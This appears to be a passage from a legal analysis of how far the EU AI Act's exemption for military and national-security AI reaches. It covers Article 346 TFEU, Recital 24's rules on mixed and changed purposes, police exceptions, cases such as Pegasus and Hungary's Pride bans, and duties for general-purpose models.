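The critics' case on military systems starts from trade. Douwe Korff, a specialist in human rights and data-protection law, set it out in a 2022 opinion for ECNL. He concedes that the EU cannot regulate member states' national-security activities as such. But he argues that a company that sells an AI system to a defence ministry is taking part in a market, and the EU already regulates the market in weapons. Directive 2009/81 governs how public authorities award defence contracts. Directive 2009/43 governs the licences companies need to move military goods, including software, between member states. Lawmakers based both directives on the EU's internal-market powers.

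The Court has applied EU law inside the armed forces as well. In 2000 it held that EU equality law did not allow Germany to bar women from almost all armed posts. In 2021 it held that the EU's limits on working time can cover a soldier's routine duties, but not military operations or operational training. EU law could divide military AI in a similar way, covering recruitment software but not targeting.

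The Council of the European Union's *Opinion of the Legal Service* (2022) also gives some support to Korff's argument, although it is about police and courts. The Council's lawyers explained that the legal basis of an EU law depends on its main aim and content. The proposed AI Act set product-safety rules for a type of software, which remained part of the internal market even if public authorities might buy it. They cited a 2019 ruling in which the Court upheld stricter EU rules on firearms as an internal-market measure, even though the rules were also meant to counter terrorism. The same reasoning seems to apply in principle to sales to an army.

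However, the same opinion suggests a limit. The lawyers defended Article 114 partly because the proposal did not tell the police whether or how to use a high-risk system. The restrictions on real-time facial recognition do, and they rest on the data-protection power in Article 16 TFEU, which covers national authorities only when they act within the scope of EU law. The EU therefore probably could not use that power to impose the same restrictions on an intelligence service working alone.

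The two defence directives are also weaker precedents than they appear. They regulate tenders and licences, not how safe or accurate a weapon must be, and the procurement directive excludes contracts for intelligence activities. Meershoek (2022), in *Legal Basis for Regulating Military Strategic Procurement*, argues that the EU adopted the procurement directive on the wrong legal basis, because it was meant to help develop military capabilities for the common defence policy, and those capabilities belong entirely to the member states. If Meershoek is right, the legislature exceeded its powers when it adopted the directive that Korff uses as his main example.

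But the directive is still in force, and the objection depends on its military aim. A law that requires accuracy and human oversight of AI products in general has a different aim, even if some of the buyers are armies. A law written specifically to control autonomous weapons would be much easier to challenge.

Governments have been slow to accept even the existing rules. The French think tank IRIS (2026) describes an "acceptability problem" with the procurement directive, which the Commission now wants to reform. Some of those involved support the Commission, and others oppose it or are cautious.

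### How far Article 346 goes

Article 346 (text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) gives member states two separate rights. A state does not have to supply information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. It may also take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in the production of or trade in "arms, munitions and war material". These measures must not distort competition in products that are not specifically for military purposes.

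The right concerning arms applies to products on a list that the Council drew up in 1958. The list includes firing computers and military electronic equipment, so software for a weapon could plausibly fall under it. Ordinary surveillance software does not obviously belong on the list, so an intelligence service would have to rely mainly on the right to withhold information.

For decades, governments read the article as excluding the whole defence sector from EU law, according to the EUISS, the EU's institute for security studies. The Court has since made clear that it is a derogation, a permitted departure from rules that otherwise apply, and that states must justify it case by case. In its guidance, the European Commission tells governments to identify the security interest at stake and assess whether they need to set the procurement rules aside to protect it.

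Two governments have lost cases on this point. Italy had bought helicopters without a competitive tender, and the European Court of Justice (2008) held that the ordinary rules apply to equipment whose military use is "hardly certain" and to helicopters that military corps would use for civilian purposes. Austria lost in 2018 after it gave contracts for printing passports directly to its former state printing office. In *Thoughts on the converging exceptions to the EU procurement rules*, Sanchez-Graells stresses that a government that invokes security must prove that a competitive tender could not have protected its security.

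This case law weakens the defenders' argument. States would not need Article 346's derogation for arms if the treaties already put all military products beyond the EU's reach. Article 346 also requires a government to justify each use, whereas the AI Act exempts every exclusively military system in advance, with no justification required beyond the system's purpose.

In practice, the difference might be smaller. Loyens & Loeff's *Belgian State Council confirms wide discretion under Article 346 TFEU* describes a dispute over a 20-year defence partnership that the Belgian government had not opened to competition. The claimant argued that this was disproportionate and that the government could have divided the contract into lots. Belgium's highest administrative court confirmed that governments have wide discretion under Article 346. Meershoek finds that member states still rely on it extensively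 for military purchases. If the AI Act had covered weapons, governments would probably have invoked Article 346 for the most sensitive ones, and national courts might often have let them.

### What the treaties forbid, what they permit and what lawmakers chose

The treaties probably forbid the EU from using an internal-market law to decide how an intelligence service runs its operations or how an army fights. They probably permit it to set requirements for the companies that supply both. The table applies this distinction to some typical cases. The Court has not settled any of them.

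| Activity | Could an internal-market law cover it? | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells surveillance software to an intelligence service | Probably | The state's right to withhold sensitive information |
| An intelligence service runs the software itself | Probably not | Article 4(2) TEU |
| A company sells AI for a weapon | Probably, for general safety requirements | Article 346, case by case |
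| An army uses AI to sort job applicants | Probably | Secrecy, in some posts |
| An army uses AI in combat | Almost certainly not | Article 4(2) TEU and the separate rules on defence policy |

Lawmakers therefore had a choice about the sale of these systems, and other EU laws show the options. The Council's lawyers named the Machinery Directive as one of the models for the AI Act's requirements. That directive excludes machinery specially designed for military or police purposes, so a broad exclusion has precedents in product law. By contrast, REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, applies to the armed forces by default and lets each member state exempt particular substances where defence requires it.

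A clause like the one in REACH would have made governments decide which military AI systems needed an exemption. It would also have meant more work for defence ministries and more uncertainty for their suppliers, so the Council's preference for a general rule is understandable as policy. But while the treaties support an exemption for operations, they don't seem to require one for every product that a company sells exclusively to an army or an intelligence service.

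### Other routes open to the EU

The EU could also regulate military AI outside the AI Act, most directly through a decision under the Common Foreign and Security Policy. The EU's 2008 common position on arms exports is a precedent. It requires member states to assess export licences against eight criteria, including respect for human rights in the destination country. A similar decision could require human control over the use of force or common standards for testing. It would avoid the dispute over Article 114, but in principle any government could veto it, the Court of Justice would have little power to enforce it, and Parliament would have no vote.

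Another option is a separate law on the sale of military AI. Like the 2009 directives, it could leave the use of the systems to the states. It could require suppliers to test a system and explain its limits to the buyer, with special arrangements for secret information. The Commission's planned reform of defence procurement might offer a chance to add similar requirements to public contracts. A majority of governments could adopt the separate law together with Parliament, but Meershoek's objection would apply fully because the law would cover only military equipment. Willing governments could also conclude an agreement among themselves, which would bind only those that joined.

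The EU has gone furthest by attaching conditions to its funding. The European Defence Fund, with a budget of nearly €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, is based on the treaty provisions on industry and research, so Parliament and a majority of governments could adopt its rules. The Fund cannot finance weapons without meaningful human control, but it can still finance early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. The EU can therefore require human control of weapons without unanimous agreement among governments, at least in projects that seek its funding. But the Fund's regulation does not define "meaningful human control", and the Commission has to judge for each application whether the proposed weapon allows enough of it.

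## Where does the exemption end in practice?

The exemption depends on a system's purpose, which can change quickly. The same face-recognition software can be used to guard an army base and, later that day, to look for shoplifters. Recital 24 sets out rules for such cases, and a court would probably follow them because they fit the words "where and in so far" and "exclusively" in Article 2(3).

### Mixed and changed purposes

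The recital, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, has three main rules:

- If a company sells a system for an exempt purpose and also for another one, such as police work, the Act covers the system and the company must make it comply.
- An army or intelligence service may still use that system for exempt purposes, and the Act does not apply to that use. The same is true of a product made only for civilians or the police.
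- If anyone uses a military or national-security system for something else, even temporarily, the Act applies. The recital's examples are civilian, humanitarian, law-enforcement and public-security purposes. Whoever puts the system to the new use must ensure that it complies, unless it already does.

The last rule puts the burden on the user, who may know little about how the developer built the system. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) add that compliance must be verified before the new use begins. Under Article 25, a user who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose also takes on the provider's duties. A police force that took over an army's face-recognition system would probably take on these duties, and it would need technical records that only the developer may have.

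Article 25 refers to systems already "placed on the market or put into service", and it is uncertain whether an exempt sale counts. The European Commission is preparing separate guidance on Article 25, according to its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

A company probably can't avoid the Act just by labelling its product "national security only". Under the draft guidelines, a system's purpose depends on everything the provider publishes about it, including sales material. Terms of service that rule out high-risk uses are not enough if the company's own examples promote them. The draft does not apply this test to the exemption in Article 2(3), but by the same reasoning, the label would not exempt a product that the company demonstrates to police forces.

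### One product, three users

Suppose a company sells software that compares live camera images with a list of wanted faces. An army, an intelligence service and a police force in the same member state all buy it. Because the police are among the customers, the company must meet the Act's duties for providers once they apply, but the three buyers' legal positions as users differ.

| Use | What the text settles | What it leaves open |
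|---|---|---|
| The army scans faces on a peacekeeping mission | Defending its own base is exempt; a purely humanitarian use is not | Patrols, crowd control and other tasks in between |
| The intelligence service scans a protest | The use is exempt if its purpose is exclusively national security | Whether this protest is a matter of national security, and who checks |
| The police scan the same protest | The Act applies, and live scanning is lawful only for listed purposes | Whether a government could present a counter-terrorism operation as national security |

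ECNL, which raised the peacekeeping question in 2022, pointed out that the EU treaty lists peacekeeping, conflict prevention, and humanitarian and rescue tasks together as missions for which the Union may use military means. Recital 24 places humanitarian purposes outside the exemption but does not mention peacekeeping. A soldier who checks faces at a food distribution point could therefore be on a defence mission under the treaty while using a system that the Act regulates. Even if the Act applied, the relevant rules would be those for high-risk systems, because the ban on real-time face recognition covers only law enforcement.

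The Commission's guidelines treat an intelligence agency's use of live face recognition to gather intelligence as exempt. If the agency is looking for someone it believes is about to bomb a march, the exemption almost certainly applies. If it is recording who attends a peaceful march, a national-security purpose is hard to see. If it passes its matches to the police so that they can prosecute ordinary offences, the use is no longer exclusively for national security.

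The Act contains no special procedure for deciding whether a system is exempt. A supervisory authority has no power over exempt systems, so it might have to show that the Act applies to a system before it could demand the documents needed to prove that.

The limit of the exemption is clearer for police. According to the guidelines, the Act applies whenever AI is used to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, or to prevent threats to public security. The Act also expressly lets police use live face recognition, under certain conditions, to prevent a terrorist attack. That permission would have little point if police counter-terrorism were already exempt as national security. The rules that apply to police may still vary by country, because Denmark and Ireland have treaty opt-outs that let them decline some of them.

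The guidelines also place the EU's own security agencies, such as Europol and the border agency Frontex, within the Act.

### National security and public security

The intelligence service's position depends on what national security means. In paragraph 135 of *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice defined it as the state's overriding interest in protecting its essential functions and the basic interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, particularly direct threats to society, the population or the state itself, "such as terrorist activities". In other cases, the Court has held that road safety and the organisation of the courts are not matters of national security.

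In paragraphs 136 and 137, the Court distinguished threats to national security, by their nature, seriousness and specific circumstances, from serious crime and from the "general and permanent risk" of tensions or disturbances, even serious ones, that affect public security. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) recounts that in a later case on data retention, the Court required the threat to be genuine, either present or foreseeable, and supported by sufficiently concrete circumstances.

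National security and public security overlap considerably. Vogiatzoglou notes that another EU regulation describes public security as involving a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to one of society's fundamental interests, with examples including threats to institutions and to the survival of the population. EU law also regulates terrorism and cyberattacks, which can affect both. In Vogiatzoglou's reading, the two differ mainly in timing, since a threat to national security is severe and present or foreseeable, while a threat to public security is general and permanent.

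A French law of 2024 shows how hard this distinction is to apply. It allows the experimental use of an algorithm to detect foreign interference, which the parliamentary intelligence committee called an "omnipresent and lasting threat". Foreign interference can destabilise a state, but that description sounds similar to the permanent risk that the Court assigned to public security.

A developer has to decide before the sale whether the Act applies, when no particular threat exists yet. ECNL argued that developers will not distinguish between a system for investigating organised drug crime and one for investigating a bomb threat, and that it is "practically and legally impossible" to identify exclusively national-security technology in advance. This slightly overstates the problem, because a developer doesn't have to classify every future threat. It knows what it is advertising and to whom,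 and if it also sells to the police it must comply anyway. The decision is hardest for a company that sells only to intelligence services, since it cannot know whether they will use the system only for national security.

### Exceptions for the police

The AI Act also contains exceptions for police and border authorities, which press and campaign accounts often conflate with the military and national-security exemption in Article 2(3). A police force that uses one of these exceptions is still subject to the Act, because the exception only removes or weakens a particular rule. Under Article 2(3), none of the Act's rules apply.

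The ban on live face recognition has three groups of exceptions: searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state must first pass a law that allows such use. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, obtain the authorisation described earlier and notify the authorities of each use. The ban on predicting crime covers predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that rests on verifiable facts about criminal activity.

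The high-risk rules have other gaps. *Automating Authority*, a report by the civil liberties and policing monitor Statewatch, criticises the secrecy around police systems and the rule that lets providers decide for themselves that a system in a listed field is not high-risk. It also describes a total exemption until 2030 for the EU's large policing and migration databases. The Commission's draft guidelines describe a narrower exemption, which gives AI components that enter use before August 2027 until 31 December 2030 to comply.

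These may well be serious weaknesses, and they probably matter more to most people than the exemption does, because people are more likely to encounter the police than an intelligence service. But narrowing Article 2(3) would not remove any of these weaknesses.

### Pegasus, Pride and the evidence of misuse

ECNL's main example of security technology that spread to other uses is the Pegasus spyware. ECNL wrote that Pegasus was nominally for national security, but that authorities allegedly also used it for law enforcement and abused it there. Vogiatzoglou calls the scandal a bad precedent for governments that invoke national security to avoid EU oversight.

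The Pegasus example shows that customers can use a product for purposes other than those its supplier describes. It is weaker evidence about the AI Act, because the Act covers only software that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, and spyware that copies the contents of a phone may not do this. If Pegasus did count as an AI system, police use of it would fall within the Act under Recital 24.

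Prabu and Wisniak of ECNL collected further cases. In 2018 the Spanish organisation Civio asked for the source code of BOSCO, a government program that decides who receives help with electricity bills. The government refused on grounds of national security. In 2025 Spain's Supreme Court rejected that argument and ordered access. Serbia, which is not an EU member, gave the same reason for withholding an algorithm used in social services. Both disputes were about access to information and began before the AI Act existed, but they show that governments will stretch "national security" to cover welfare software.

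The Hungarian case is better known but shows less about the exemption. In 2025 Hungary made it an offence to take part in Pride events and, according to Prabu and Wisniak, used face recognition against protesters. ECNL and two other groups urged the Commission to bring proceedings for breach of the AI Act. Prabu and Wisniak note, in a passage that seems to date from 2025, that Hungary had not invoked national security, but they fear it could easily do so.

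So far, the case is an alleged breach of a ban that applies to the police, and the immediate problem is enforcement. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them.

Prabu and Wisniak do not report a case in which a government relied on Article 2(3) itself. This is only weak evidence that governments are not using it, because security agencies classify much of their work and a government that considers a system exempt does not have to announce it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence and national security out of its survey partly because governments often do not publish their rules in these fields, so researchers who find no rule cannot tell whether one exists.

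### Military systems in civilian life

Critics also worry about military products that later enter civilian use. In March 2026 Besliu reported a dispute over whether the Act's checks can work at that point. Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi argued that they come too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected the data and trained the model, or what assumptions it built in. Frank Slijper of PAX warned that a system developed on classified or biased data, or on data that people never agreed to share, might fail EU standards. Ajanovic added that authorities routinely use tools built to detect terrorists against street activists.

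If the new user of a high-risk system can't show where the data came from or how the system performs, the system does not comply with the Act and nobody may use it for the new purpose. The objection still has force in practice because the user may be a police force that wants the system and must check it with incomplete records. The high-risk duties also do not start until December 2027.

Gambula of Lexify pointed to the standards that defence procurement already imposes, and added that member states can adopt shared European frameworks, such as a reference system for technical defence standards, as a baseline for EU-funded projects. Such standards should reduce the risk that a system doesn't work. But a test of whether software recognises enemy vehicles in bad weather gives little evidence of whether it misidentifies Black civilians more often than white ones, and the results may be secret.

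Besliu names two projects that the European Defence Fund supports. FaRADAI, an €18 million project that includes the German company Hensoldt, develops AI that can adapt to military settings where data is scarce. EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project led by the Spanish company Indra, automates the handling of cyber incidents on military networks.

Both companies also develop dual-use technology. Indra markets its IndraMind system for defence operations and civil infrastructure, and Hensoldt makes computers that can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft. Hensoldt says that nobody has used these computers or sensors for civilian purposes, and it referred questions about FaRADAI to the project's coordinator. Besliu does not report any civilian use of technology from either project. The projects show how technology could move from military to civilian use, and because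 the EU does not track them after they end, outsiders might not notice if it did.

### Will companies build exempt products?

Vogiatzoglou gives a reason why the exemption may have less effect than its critics fear. Security agencies may lack the money and staff to build their own AI, so they depend on companies. A company that wants to sell to both the police and intelligence services must either make one product that complies with the Act or maintain a second, exempt version for a small market. The second version might not be profitable, in which case intelligence services would mostly buy products that meet the Act's requirements. Vogiatzoglou suggests that the exemption might serve "more as a power play" than as a rule that governments use.

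This is plausible for face recognition and data analysis, which many police forces buy, but much less plausible for targeting software, which has no civilian market, or for tools that an agency writes itself.

The economic argument also covers only part of the Act, so it offers some reassurance about faulty software but very little about surveillance. A compliant product comes with accuracy tests, records and technical documentation, but an intelligence service that buys one still doesn't need a judge's permission under the Act to scan a crowd. The ban on live face recognition restricts only use, so a company can sell the same product to the police and the intelligence service, and each then follows its own rules.

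### General-purpose AI models

Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems", but the Act also has rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Under Recital 97, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Model providers must document their models and comply with copyright law, and providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

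The wording of Article 2 suggests that the duties on general-purpose models still apply when a military uses the models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text, in which the two research exclusions cover "AI systems or AI models", while the military exemption in paragraph 3 does not mention models. On this reading, a company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU keeps its duties even if an army builds a targeting system on it, although the targeting system is exempt.

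A model that a company makes solely for one defence ministry is a harder case. Under the first sentence of Article 2(3), nothing in the Act, including its rules on models, may affect national-security competences, and a ministry could argue that handing over the model's documentation would affect them.

A ministry that trains its own model raises a further problem, because a provider's duties begin when it places a model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider can do this by building the model into its own system and putting that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal uses that do not affect people's rights, unless the model has systemic risk. Read literally, these rules might cover a very large model that a ministry built for itself, which the lawmakers do not seem to have intended.

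In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers AI that an ordinary company develops and uses only internally. No court ruling or Commission guidance seems to settle the question for military use either. If the Act's duties still apply when an army uses a model, they bind the company that makes the model and do not limit which targets the army chooses with it.
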